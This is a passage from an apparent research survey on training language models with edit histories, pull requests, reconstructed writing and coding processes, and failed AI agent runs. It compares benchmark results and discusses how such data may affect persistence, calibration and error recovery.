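The model trained only on added lines had no examples of faulty lines being removed, but training on deletions as well hardly helped. Ross and colleagues believe this is because the synthetic edits treat all lines alike, whereas students concentrate their edits on the parts of a program that tend to go wrong, such as function definitions. This supports training on genuine mistakes and fits Wu and colleagues' finding that models trained on randomly placed errors often failed to detect natural ones.

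A program can pass the test by running without errors and still not do what the student wanted, and a model could pass by deleting the broken part. The researchers also left out the model trained on final programs, which had never learned to continue from one version to the next. The result therefore compares real edits with artificial ones and doesn't show whether training on edit histories works better than training on finished programs.

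### Predicting persistence and being persistent

A model that predicts persistence well may not be persistent. Suppose that 70% of students with a certain kind of trace stop after their second error. A well-calibrated model of these students gives another attempt a probability of 30%, and if it generates traces with that probability, it will also stop 70% of the time. This is the right forecast for a teacher who wants to know which students need help, but a coding assistant that behaved the same way would give up on most tasks after using little of its budget.

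Ross and colleagues changed the model's behavior by replacing the real student's embedding with that of a "strong student", someone who had left many traces and rarely backtracked. More of the trace model's programs then ran, but they looked less like the real student's. The embedding therefore acts like a label placed before an attempt. But a student who rarely moved away from the final program may not have needed much persistence. To make the model imitate persistence, a developer would have to choose students who failed repeatedly before succeeding.

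The models also produced all the remaining versions without anyone running the programs in between. They therefore had no feedback on whether an attempt had failed, while a persistent programmer has to respond to the error that actually occurred.

Traces don't show why a student stopped, either, whether because the program was finished or because the lesson was over.

Some tools for professional programmers also predict the programmer's next edit. Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Next Edit Prediction*, trained models to infer its location and content from recent edits. *NES* (2025) describes a similar system that found the right location 75.6% of the time and wrote exactly the right edit 27.7% of the time. These scores don't measure whether the system can recover from a bad edit.

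### Commits as training data

Professional code offers much more data, but in a form that hides most failed attempts. *Seed-Coder* (2025), a report from the technology company ByteDance, describes a family of 8-billion-parameter code models whose training data included 74 million commits from 140,000 repositories that met minimum standards of popularity and activity. After processing, the commits made up about 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the 6-trillion-token corpus.

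Each training example gave the model a commit message, the project's introductory file, its directory structure and five relevant files from before the commit. The model had to predict which files the programmer changed and how. Because the commit message describes the change that the programmer kept, this trained the model to carry out a decision someone had already made rather than to notice that an approach had failed.

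The models were also trained on finished files, entire repositories and web pages, so their good results on code editing can't be credited to the commits. Other developers have used commits in different ways. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) describes examples that follow a repository over a project's life, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tasks made from commits, with explanations that a model added afterwards.

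### Pull requests compared with other data

Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared different versions of the data while keeping the later training the same. They started with Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter code model from Alibaba, and continued its pretraining on merged pull requests. They converted each change into search-and-replace blocks and checked that applying the blocks reproduced the programmer's final code exactly. They also added the text of any linked issue, usually a bug report or feature request.

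They then fine-tuned the models and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

| Data for continued pretraining | Tokens | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 17.6% |
| Pull requests prepared in an older style | 17.4 billion | 20.4% |
| Cleaned pull requests, Python only | 3.8 billion | 27.8% |
| Cleaned pull requests, twelve languages | 17.7 billion | 30.6% |

The two large sets have almost the same number of tokens, so most of the difference between them comes from how the researchers prepared the data. Experiments on the Python data confirm this. Accuracy fell from 27.8% to 24.4% when the researchers used the standard format for code changes, which depends on line numbers, and to 25.7% when they left out the linked issues. Training on the older style of data also damaged the model's general programming ability. Its score on HumanEval, a test of short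 programs, fell from 54.1% to 47.6%, whereas training on the cleaned data raised it to 59.8%.

The main experiments do not include a model trained on the same number of tokens of finished code from the same repositories, so they show that training on well-prepared pull requests is useful, but not that training on a record of changes is better than training on more code. The researchers had also removed the unmerged pull requests, so the gains did not come from rejected work.

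Zhu and colleagues used mistakes more directly in fine-tuning. They had a related Qwen model choose which files and passages needed editing, then added its wrong choices to the training examples. The correct response to a wrongly chosen file was "No changes needed". This raised the final score from 27.4% to 30.6%. The method resembles DAgger, although the errors came from a related model rather than the one being trained.

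### Longer work, but as many loops

The same study comes closest to measuring persistence in professional code. The researchers fine-tuned their models on 491 successful runs by coding agents, then let the models work on issues for up to 100 turns. The table compares how models with and without the earlier training on pull requests performed on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues.

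| Measure | Lite, without | Lite, with | Verified, without | Verified, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended with no change to the code | 21.0% | 16.3% | 16.6% | 14.3% |
| Runs stuck in a loop | 28.7% | 26.7% | 23.7% | 24.7% |
| Average number of turns | 37.8 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 38.4 |
| Issues solved | 16.1% | 20.7% | 19.5% | 24.7% |

Models trained on pull requests worked longer and ended without a result less often, but they got stuck in loops about as often as before. One might expect this from a model that has become better at editing code without learning to recognize a repeated failure. The test can't confirm that explanation, because the models did not start from the same failed states and may have worked longer only because they found more to do. Failed runs are a different kind of training data and have their own effects on loops.

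### When later training reduces the benefit

The value of pull requests also depends on the training that follows. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) continued pretraining a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on 68.6 billion tokens from merged pull requests. Each example contained the relevant files followed by the commits in order, with a summary and improved commit messages written by another model. After fine-tuning on a fairly weak set of agent runs, the model solved 46.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 38.0% without the pull requests. After fine-tuning on a stronger set, it solved 58.2% with the pull requests and 56.6% without them.

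So the gain shrank from 8.4 percentage points to 1.6. Good examples in fine-tuning may teach much of what the model would otherwise learn from pull requests. An effect on calibration or honesty could shrink in the same way.

*daVinci-Dev* also gives a reason to doubt that commits can teach the whole process. A commit history shows which files changed, but not how the programmer found them, what else they read, or how failed tests led to later edits. The commits are in their real order, but the examples include only the relevant files, so the model is not trained on searches through irrelevant ones.

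A simple way to test whether the intermediate commits help would be to train one model on the final change in each pull request and another on the separate commits that led to it, with equal numbers of tokens. Yang and colleagues had both kinds of data for their Kimi-Dev model, about 50 billion tokens of final changes and 20 billion tokens of commit sequences, but they trained on them together, along with synthetic data. They varied the total from 50 to 150 billion tokens and found that more was better, but this does not show how much each kind of data contributed. Even the proposed experiment would cover only false starts that a programmer saved on the way to an accepted change.

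Training on edit histories can also inflate SWE-bench scores, because the histories may contain the answers. Chopra found that the text of a typical SWE-bench fix survives in 18 later versions of the files it changed, so removing the original commit isn't enough. The pull-request projects excluded the benchmark's repositories, which is much safer, although copies of the same code can remain in other repositories.

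### Edit sequences without mistakes

Edit data may help partly for reasons unrelated to failure. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024), in *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis*, turned finished programs into artificial edit histories with an algorithm called LintSeq. It deletes a random line and runs a linter, a tool that checks code for errors without running it. If the deletion caused new errors, for example because another line uses a variable that no longer exists, LintSeq deletes the affected lines too. It repeats this until the program is empty. In reverse order, the deletions become a series of additions that build the program in sensible pieces.

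Every line in such a sequence remains in the final program, so the data contain no dead ends. The researchers split about 88,900 example programs in this way, five times each. They then fine-tuned six models with 150 million to 14 billion parameters on the edit sequences and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on the whole programs for the same number of steps.

The smallest model's success rate on HumanEval rose from 9.1% to 12.8%, and a 400-million-parameter model's rose from 11.3% to 13.4%. These differences are not much larger than the margins of error. For the four larger models, from Google, Microsoft and Meta, the average gain was 2.3 percentage points on HumanEval and between 1.1 and 4.3 points on three other tests. The advantage grew when the models could make many attempts, even with the same amount of computation, because the models trained on edits wrote more varied programs.

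LintSeq produced this variety without showing the model any failures, so an improvement from training on real edit histories may not come from their dead ends. The quality of the pieces also matters. When Piterbarg and colleagues deleted lines at random without the linter, the small models' HumanEval scores fell by about 30%.

The Pencil Code study's synthetic traces, like LintSeq's, build programs by adding lines, so they partly control for the effect of real mistakes. The model trained on real traces wrote more varied final programs than the one trained on synthetic traces, and recovered from errors more often. Real edits therefore seem to teach a model more than how to write in steps. The mistakes may not be the cause, though, because real edits also differ from LintSeq's in order, size and timing, and nobody has taken real traces and removed only the dead ends.

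### Revisions of prose

It is even harder to tell from a revision whether earlier prose was wrong, because prose can't be tested by running it, as a program can. The author may have corrected a false claim, shortened a sentence or rewritten the text for a different audience.

PEER (plan, edit, explain, repeat), a language model that Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta presented in 2022, learned to revise text from Wikipedia's edit history. The researchers used editors' comments on their changes as plans, so the model learned to connect a short instruction with the edit that followed. Because most other texts have no public history, they also trained a model to undo edits and used it to invent earlier drafts of finished texts.

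Wikipedia's histories keep edits that another editor later reversed. Many of those edits are vandalism, and others were made during disputes between editors. A model trained to treat every reversed edit as a mistake would learn which side won these disputes as well as which claims were false.

PEER's tests included making biased sentences neutral and updating articles with new information. These tasks are close to correcting claims, but they test whether a model can make an edit on request. A model can do this well and still overstate claims in its own writing.

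ScholaWrite, the annotated collection of edits to five preprints, is much closer to a full record of the writing process because it records the writers' changes as they typed. The annotations can help a model learn when people switch between planning, drafting and revising. Five papers are far too few to pretrain on or to show how researchers in general correct their claims.

Neither PEER nor ScholaWrite measured whether training on revisions changes how a model hedges or how confident it is in its own claims. It's also unclear which way the effect would go. *The Paper Behind the Paper* gives "this needs a stronger claim" as its example of an adviser's comment on a draft. The most common edit in the six papers was to replace a vague term with a specific one. A model trained on such revisions might learn that good writing is bolder than the first draft.

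Other revisions that would have made the claims more modest came too late. One of the six papers promised results "across domains, from finance to healthcare" in its introduction, but its experiments covered only one domain. Reviewers objected, and the paper was rejected. The group usually wrote its final introductions last, once it knew what the experiments supported. A revision history that includes the experiments would let a model learn to fit a claim to the evidence, because the successive introductions alone show only that the claim changed.

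Edits that strengthen or weaken a claim would allow a direct test. One model could train on Wikipedia edits that change "causes" to "may cause", or the reverse, together with the sources the editors cited. Another could train on the same sources and only the final wording. Both would then write about new evidence, and readers who know that evidence would judge whether each claim was too strong or too weak. Counting hedges would not be enough, because a model could write "may" in every sentence, even when the evidence is conclusive.

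## Working processes reconstructed from finished papers and code

Because real edit histories are scarce and incomplete, several groups have had a language model read a finished artifact and write a process that could have led to it. This data is plentiful and easy to produce, but the model writes it from an artifact that already shows how the work turned out.

### A writing process for 1.8 million papers

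Xu and colleagues used three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model as generators, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each generator took a paper through the same steps:

1. It summarized every section separately.
2. From the title and the summaries, it wrote a request that might have prompted someone to write the paper.
3. It wrote an overall plan, to which the pipeline added the section summaries as an outline.
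4. Before each section, it wrote a deliberation about what the section should establish, after reading the real section and summaries of the others.
5. After reading the real abstract, it wrote a deliberation about which findings the abstract should include.

For one statistics paper, the invented request is for a way to model counts when many are zero and a few are extreme. The plan describes this problem and compares the intended method with two standard ones. The paper's sections then follow unchanged, each preceded by its deliberation.

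The researchers continued pretraining a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 30 billion tokens of trajectories and 20 billion tokens of educational web text. The main control replaced the trajectories with 30 billion tokens of the same papers as plain text. Because unfolding a paper into a trajectory roughly doubles its length, the trajectory models were trained on about half as much of the papers' own text as the control. The researchers fine-tuned all the models in the table on one shared dataset before the writing tests and on another before the reasoning tests.

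| Continued pretraining | Writing average | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.90 | 46.32 |
| Web text only | 51.08 | 44.30 |
| Plain papers and web text | 52.12 | – |
| Trajectories from the 4B generator and web text | 54.34 | 46.82 |
| Trajectories from the 9B generator and web text | 53.48 | 46.66 |
| Trajectories from the 27B generator and web text | 53.59 | 45.66 |

GPT-5.5 graded the writing, and two other judge models also ranked all three trajectory models above the plain-paper model. The gains were largest on academic writing, which was measured partly with a test that Xu and colleagues had built from papers in a similar way. The trajectory models showed no consistent gain on a test of writing to a required length. Each model comes from a single training run, so it's hard to say how much of a one- or two-point difference is due to chance.

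The reasoning scores stayed within 0.7 points of those of the model without continued pretraining. That test didn't include a plain-paper model, so it doesn't show whether the deliberations affected reasoning.

Even the gain in writing may come from the outlines rather than the deliberations. Each trajectory contains an outline of the whole paper before its first section, and practice in following an outline could by itself improve long texts. Training on the outlines without the deliberations would test this.

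The 9-billion-parameter generator wrote "wait" and "let me check" more often than the other generators. Counting these phrases doesn't show whether any of the checks changed the plan.

### Repositories turned into simulated projects

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding by Reconstruction*, did something similar for about 300,000 code repositories. A Qwen3 model simulated a small team of AI agents. The main agent wrote the project's requirements and decided the order in which to create the files. For each file, a sub-agent made a plan, read any other files it needed and wrote the code.

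To keep the simulation close to the real project, the researchers gave the model the list of files, the links between them and an outline of each file's contents. They also replaced whatever code the simulated agents read or wrote with the real code, so only the reasoning and the sequence of actions were invented.

They then improved the reasoning with a search. For each thought, the model proposed two alternatives, and the search kept the better one if it made the real code easier to predict. The measure was perplexity,

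$$\mathrm{PPL}(x \mid z) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid z, x_{<t})\Bigr),$$

where $x$ is the real code, $T$ tokens long, and $z$ is the reasoning before it. Lower values mean that the code is less surprising. After three rounds, the sub-agents' reasoning had grown from about 900 to 2,300 tokens per project.

Zeng and colleagues continued pretraining Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20 billion tokens. Three versions differed only in 12% of the data, which was raw code from the repositories, trajectories, or trajectories improved by the search. A fourth used an existing data mixture for training on long documents. The table gives their scores in percent.

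| Test | Existing mixture | Raw code | Trajectories | Trajectories after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 16.46 | 34.76 | 36.59 | 37.20 |
| Long code, 32,000 tokens | 29.38 | 34.16 | 34.51 | 36.46 |
| Long code, 64,000 tokens | 30.52 | 27.37 | 31.05 | 30.26 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 59.67 | 61.94 | 61.94 | 60.96 |
| APTBench (skills for AI agents) | – | 29.02 | 30.10 | 29.65 |

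Most of the improvement on HumanEval came from the code itself. The best trajectory model solved four more of the 164 problems than the raw-code model. One part of APTBench tests whether a model can diagnose errors while setting up software, which is closer to recovering from failure. The score on that part rose from 22.45% with raw code to 24.49% with searched trajectories, but the score for writing bug fixes fell from 26.72% to 25.43%. These differences are too small and mixed to support a claim about persistence.

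### Thoughts added to web text

Earlier projects added reasoning to much shorter texts, with larger gains in mathematics. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* used GPT-4o-mini to write out the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind passages from mathematical web pages. After continued pretraining on the passages and this added text, a 1.1-billion-parameter model solved 25.4% of problems in the MATH test set. With the same training budget, it solved 5.7% after repeating the original 480 million tokens and 11.2% after training on 8 billion tokens of new pages.

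Paraphrases of the pages brought the score to 11.1%, or 19.4% when GPT-4o-mini also wrote out the reasoning. Much of the benefit therefore came from the added reasoning, whether or not it was written as an author's thoughts.

In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) added model-generated thinking after each document. Their prompt asked a model to simulate an expert analyzing the text, so the result is a reader's commentary, not a reconstruction of how the author worked. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The model trained on documents with commentary solved 50.1% of GSM8K problems, compared with 19.2% for the model trained on plain documents, which was trained on about three times as many documents. The commentary came from a model already trained to reason, so the model trained on it may have acquired some of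 that skill.

These results partly fit the hidden-process argument, because spelling out intermediate steps made the text easier to learn from. They also show that a large gain in accuracy doesn't require any record of how someone produced the text.

### Plans that always work

Every deliberation in Xu and colleagues' trajectories leads to text that was kept in the finished paper, so a model can't learn from them what to do after a plan fails. The generator is prompted to consider alternatives, but it has already been given summaries of the finished paper that show which one its authors chose.

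Zeng and colleagues criticize ordinary repositories for leaving out debugging, but in the trajectories of their simulated programmers, every file contains its final code the first time an agent writes it. In their short example, the agents write a two-file calculator program and finish without an error.

The generator can't add the missing failures either. Xu and colleagues sensibly required every result and claim to be recoverable from the paper, because the generator would have to invent any failed experiment that the paper doesn't mention. For example, a generator given only Knuth's program and proof could invent a plausible route to the right change of coordinates, but it couldn't recover the dead ends in Claude's log.

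Some instructions leave little room for detours. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) gives a prompt that shows a model both halves of a web document and asks for the thoughts between them. The prompt includes the instruction to "ensure every word is informative", so the model would probably leave out dead ends as wasted words. Zeng and colleagues' search has a similar bias. A thought about a design the programmer never used would usually make the real code harder to predict, so the search would tend to replace it.

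Xu and colleagues prompt the generator to reason in the first person about "expected results" after it has read summaries of the actual ones. The generated plans include the expectations that Medawar found missing from scientific papers, but these expectations are nearly always correct, which could teach a model a false picture of how often plans work.

Suppose a research group plans ten methods, finds that one works and publishes it. The trajectory reconstructed from the paper will contain one plan and one success. If a model learned from such data that its own plans always work, and gave ten new plans 100% confidence when only one would succeed, its expected calibration error would be 0.90. Plain papers also leave out the nine failures, but the trajectories train a model to write a plan and then carry it out successfully, which is much closer to what an AI agent does. Xu and colleagues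 did not ask their models how likely a plan was to succeed, so nobody has tested this prediction on their data.

The deliberations pose a related risk to honesty. They explain an author's choices in the author's voice, although, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows what the author actually thought. A model that imitates them may get better at explaining its own choices without its explanations becoming more accurate.

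The problem is worst where the text contains details that reasoning could not have produced. *REER-PT* (2026), which also uses perplexity to choose thoughts for ordinary documents, points out that some words are hard to predict because they are arbitrary names or dates. A thought can make an arbitrary date predictable only by stating or hinting at it. Training on such thoughts could teach a model to present a guess as the result of reasoning.

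### Reasoning toward a known answer

Hindsight can also reduce accuracy. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen3-8B write solutions to 935 mathematics problems in two ways. In one, it saw only the problem. In the other, it also saw the answer and had to write reasoning that led to it. They kept only correct solutions and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set.

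The copy trained on solutions written without the answer got 95.1% on 500 MATH problems, about the same as the original model. The other copy got 78.9%. On harder competition problems, the two copies got 71.7% and 44.4%. Cutting the first copy's training solutions to the length of the other's left its MATH score at 95.0%, so shorter solutions did not explain the loss.

Seeing the answer did much less damage than being told to reach it. When Qwen could see the answer but was told to derive it first, the drop in MATH score shrank from 16.2 points to 4.3, and with more neutral instructions it was about one point. Xu and colleagues' generator also had to explain how the argument would reach a known text. But Lee and colleagues found no drop on multiple-choice questions about knowledge and science, so the harm may be limited to tasks that require working something out.

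One of their results shows that continuing to write is not necessarily useful persistence. The copy trained with hindsight had learned from short solutions written with the answer already known. Without an answer to aim for, it wrote longer solutions and failed to reach an answer within its token budget on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other copy.

This is compatible with the gains from adding thoughts to web text because the experiments made different comparisons. The web-text experiments compared thoughts written with hindsight against no added thoughts, mostly in models that were poor at mathematics. Lee and colleagues compared thoughts written with hindsight against reasoning written without it, in a model that was already good at mathematics. Reconstructed thinking can therefore be better than none but worse than a real attempt. A pretraining experiment would need all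 three kinds of data to show how much worse.

Telling the generator not to reveal the answer doesn't stop the answer from influencing its reasoning. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much more certain a model became about each next word when it was given the answer. An instruction not to reveal the answer until the end reduced how many words the reasoning shared with the answer, but made the reasoning depend on the answer more. Xu and colleagues gave a similar instruction when they made their separate fine-tuning data, and discarded deliberations that mentioned "the provided answer". This kind of filter removes visible signs of hindsight, but the answer may still influence the deliberations that remain.

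Peng and colleagues had the model first write a skeleton of abstract steps, such as "plan", "infer" and "backtrack", and then fill it in. This improved scores by up to 10 points over instructing the model to hide the answer. However, the model still has the answer when it adds a "backtrack" step, so the detour is deliberate.

### Keeping the ending from the generator

The generator can also work without seeing the ending. *IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) contains 1,170 records of an AI agent developing research ideas. The agent had a broad question, its own work so far and search tools limited to material from before a set date. A second model, which had the real research proposal, sent the agent's work back if it revealed part of the ending too early, included invented evidence or strayed too far from the target.

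These records can contain rejected ideas and detours. In 482 of them, the agent's idea was not close enough to the real one to become the full proposal, and Guo kept these as records that stop at the idea. But the second model steered every agent toward a proposal that a person had selected, and Guo acknowledges that the data may underrepresent unsuccessful exploration. The agent also rejected ideas on paper rather than after a failed experiment. Guo has not tested whether training on the records helps.

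*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* contains a statistical method that could limit hindsight without a second model. After some initial training, the model writes four possible thoughts $Z$ for a passage $X$ and chooses among them at random, with weights

$$w = \frac{p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z)}{q(Z \mid X)}.$$

Here $p(Z)$ is the probability of the thought before the model sees the passage, $p(X \mid Z)$ is how well the thought predicts the passage, and $q(Z \mid X)$ is the probability of the thought once the passage is in view. Two thoughts with invented, unrealistically high probabilities show the effect:

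| Thought | $p(Z)$ | $p(X \mid Z)$ | $q(Z \mid X)$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the passage away | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Plausible in advance | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

A search based only on perplexity would keep the first thought. The weights favor the second by 20 to 1, because the first was unlikely to occur to anyone who had not read the passage. But this correction depends on how well the model estimates which thoughts are plausible without the passage, and the model learned to estimate this from thoughts that GPT-4o-mini had written with the passage in view.

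### Invented edits and real ones

One version of *Reviser* includes mistakes in its synthetic editing records. While writing out a finished text, a program occasionally typed a wrong token taken from nearby in the text, deleted it at once and typed the right one. The researcher masked the wrong tokens and later planted single mistakes to test the model. The model deleted a token that repeated the previous one about 86% of the time, but it deleted a plausible wrong token only 5% of the time, about as often as a correct one. Like the models that Wu and colleagues trained on artificial errors, it had learned to catch the kind of mistake in its training data, but not the plausible mistakes that are common in real drafts.

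The invented order of writing was also unrealistic. In the main version, the model moved its cursor about once every five tokens. When the order followed statistics from recorded human writing sessions, the model moved it about once every hundred, and two judge models clearly preferred the resulting text. Text from a model trained to write strictly from left to right did about as well, so the human order had no special benefit beyond avoiding the frequent jumps, which had made the writing worse.

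Real student traces had a clearer advantage over synthetic ones in Ross and colleagues' test of recovery from errors. But those synthetic traces came from simple rules, and a language model might invent more realistic mistakes. Researchers could test this directly with the Pencil Code records by having a language model reconstruct each student's process from the final program alone, then training one model on the reconstructions and another on the real traces.

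## Failed runs of AI agents and their effect on persistence

The software that runs an AI agent saves every thought, command and result in order, including the commands that failed, so nobody has to reconstruct the process. For many tasks, automatic tests also show whether the agent succeeded. Developers could therefore easily train on failed runs, but most throw them away.

### Why developers discard failed runs

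The usual method is rejection sampling fine-tuning. A strong teacher model attempts many tasks, and a smaller student model learns to imitate only the runs that pass the tests. Even some methods built around the student's mistakes discard failed runs. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) has the student start a task and an expert model take over partway, but still trains only on runs that pass every test.

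A student model that imitates a whole failed run also learns its mistakes, and the tests don't show which steps caused the failure.

Discarding failed runs also removes a lot of good work. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) point out that the developers of SWE-smith, a collection of runs on software tasks, discarded about 61% of the runs. Slinko and colleagues read 20 of the failed runs and classed at most 24% of the steps as mistakes.

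Successful runs contain mistakes too. A blog post on the same work, JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, describes a run in which the agent eventually fixed the bug. In step 3 the agent opened an unrelated file, which the researchers labeled unnecessary. In step 4 it began editing the code before reproducing the bug, contrary to its instructions, and they labeled this a mistake. In step 5 it wrote a test script with one faulty line, and they labeled its correction of that line in step 7 a recovery.

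Keeping only successes also shifts the training data toward easy tasks. Suppose a teacher model attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and solves 90 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones. Hard tasks make up half of its runs but only a tenth of its successful runs. The student then sees the fewest runs on the tasks where it will most often need to recover from a failure.

### One teacher's failures and another's successes

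Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, trained student models on failed runs alone. They turned questions from the programming forum StackOverflow into tasks that an agent solves by typing commands in a terminal. Several teacher models solved the same 8,100 tasks, and the researchers fine-tuned two students, Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, on each teacher's runs. They also fine-tuned both students on 2,500 runs in which one teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, failed. The table shows the students' success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks.

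| Runs used for training | Number | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, successful | 8,100 | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 told to inspect files first | 8,100 | – | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, successful | 8,100 | 10.5% | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, successful and without error messages | 1,700 | 7.9% | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, failed | 2,500 | 3.5% | 16.1% |

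The larger student did about as well when trained on DeepSeek's failed runs as on Claude's successful ones, and the difference of 0.7 percentage points is less than one task. But this comparison changes both the teacher and the outcome. With DeepSeek as the teacher in both cases, successful runs were better, even when there were only 1,700 of them. That comparison has a similar problem, because the 1,700 runs come from tasks that every teacher solved without an error message, while the failed runs probably come from harder tasks. A fair test would compare successful and failed runs by the same teacher on the same tasks. Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek attempt 1,100 hard tasks five times each, so they may already have such pairs.

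The teachers' working habits explain much of the difference between them. Claude averaged 3.8 turns per task and DeepSeek 7.3, partly because DeepSeek inspected files and folders more often before changing them. In DeepSeek's successful runs, 13.4% of actions followed a look at the same file or folder, compared with 2.5% for Claude. In DeepSeek's failed runs, the figure was 14.1%. Telling Claude to inspect everything first made its runs much better training data. Masking the turns in which DeepSeek only inspected something lowered the larger student's score from 20.6% to 13.8%.

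DeepSeek's failed runs seem to have taught the student to check before acting, which DeepSeek does whether or not it succeeds. Nothing in the study suggests that the errors themselves helped. Yang and colleagues compared the shortest and longest successful attempts at each hard task. The longest had more turns with errors (3.8 versus 2.7), and the larger student did slightly worse after training on them than on the shortest (12.7% versus 13.9%).

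The smaller student gained only one point from the failed runs. Yang and colleagues conclude that a student has to be fairly capable to pick out what is useful in an imperfect run. Their best model scored 24.3% after training on 12,800 successful and 2,500 failed runs, but they did not report results for a version trained without the failed runs.

### Choosing which steps to learn from

Slinko and colleagues tried to train a model on the good steps of failed runs without teaching it the bad ones. They had Claude Sonnet 4 read each failed run and mark the harmful steps. They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen code model on the runs with the loss masked on the marked steps. The table shows how many of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified each version solved, averaged over at least seven rounds of testing for the trained versions.

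| Training data | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failed runs, mistakes masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| The same 10,000 runs, mistakes masked in the failed ones | 32.2% |
| The same 10,000 runs, mistakes masked in all of them | 29.4% |

Most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model, whether or not it had succeeded. Adding unmasked failures to the successful runs lowered the score, which supports the usual practice of discarding them. With masking, adding failures instead raised the score by 1.3 points over successful runs alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. That gain is hardly larger than the average difference of 1.1 points the researchers found between two models trained the same way with different random seeds. The masked version also trained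 on twice as many runs as the successes-only version. Given seven attempts per issue, both versions solved 45.8% of the issues at least once, so the failed runs seem to have made the model more consistent without widening the range of problems it could solve.

The critic was not very accurate. On 444 steps that people had labeled, it caught only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it called harmful were not. Its instructions may also have been too strict about exploration. They required it to compare every step with the shortest correct path, which makes even a sensible dead end a mistake, and they listed opening irrelevant files as an example of harm. This might explain why masking the successful runs as well made the result worse, since it could remove the exploration that led to the solution.

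*Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a stricter test of which steps matter. It looks for points in a failed run where a different action would have led to success, and trains the model to prefer that action. This is close to Setlur and colleagues' method for wrong mathematical solutions.

Automatic error messages can replace the critic. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (Ouyang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to analyze satellite data by writing short programs. It used 100 successful runs for each of 12 tasks, and masked every turn that had caused an error message or broken a rule of the task. This method is consistent and takes few resources, but it misses mistakes that cause no error. The table compares versions of two Qwen3 models on 176 other tasks. "Error turns" is the share of a model's turns that led to an error.

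| Training data | 4B accuracy | 4B error turns | 8B accuracy | 8B error turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 45.8% | 19.3% | 53.1% |
| Error-free runs | 33.5% | 57.4% | 35.2% | 57.8% |
| Runs with errors and recoveries | 37.5% | 36.9% | 44.9% | 23.7% |
| The same runs, error turns masked | 41.5% | 31.6% | 46.6% | 18.0% |

Training on error-free runs made the models produce more errors than before, although they solved more tasks. The distribution-shift argument predicts something like this. But the reasoning in the error-free runs was also partly reconstructed, because a model wrote thoughts to go with the code after people had checked it. The other runs contained the teacher's own reasoning as it worked.

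The last two rows are a cleaner comparison, since they differ only in masking. With masking, the smaller model solved about seven more tasks and the larger one three more. Unlike Ye and colleagues' random false starts, an agent's errors probably follow patterns that a student model can learn, so masking should matter more here.

Ouyang and colleagues also used failed runs to get more successful ones. A model compared the teacher's failures with the correct solution and wrote a hint about likely errors and the kinds of tools needed. With the hints, the teacher's success rate on the 12 tasks rose from 23.5% to 69.3%, and on two tasks it rose from zero to more than half. The researchers removed the hints before training the students, so the runs may contain some of the same hindsight as reconstructed processes.

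### Recovering from the student's own failures

In a third approach, the student makes the mistakes and a stronger model corrects them. *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen3.5-9B attempt terminal tasks and saved a snapshot of the whole machine after each failed attempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then continued from the snapshot, including all the damage the student had done. It was told that the attempt had failed, but not which tests had failed. It was instructed to examine what the attempt had left behind and decide whether to repair the approach or abandon it.

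The researchers kept about 10,000 recoveries that passed the tests, then removed those in which the teacher had repeated the same failed action at least three times without a meaningful change. They fine-tuned the student on 6,000 of the rest, masking the loss on the student's own failed attempt. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the student also practiced recovering from its own recent failures. Two of every ten tasks began in a failed state, and the rest began from scratch.

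On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the original model solved 20.2% of the tasks, and the model fine-tuned on recoveries solved 25.8%. Ordinary reinforcement learning brought the score to 28.0%, while reinforcement learning with recovery practice brought it to 34.8%, or about six more tasks.

Like DAgger, this method trains the student in situations that its own mistakes created, so it avoids the weakness that Wu and colleagues found in artificial errors. The recoveries include repairs and changes of approach, whereas Wang and colleagues' corrected Lean proofs included only repairs.

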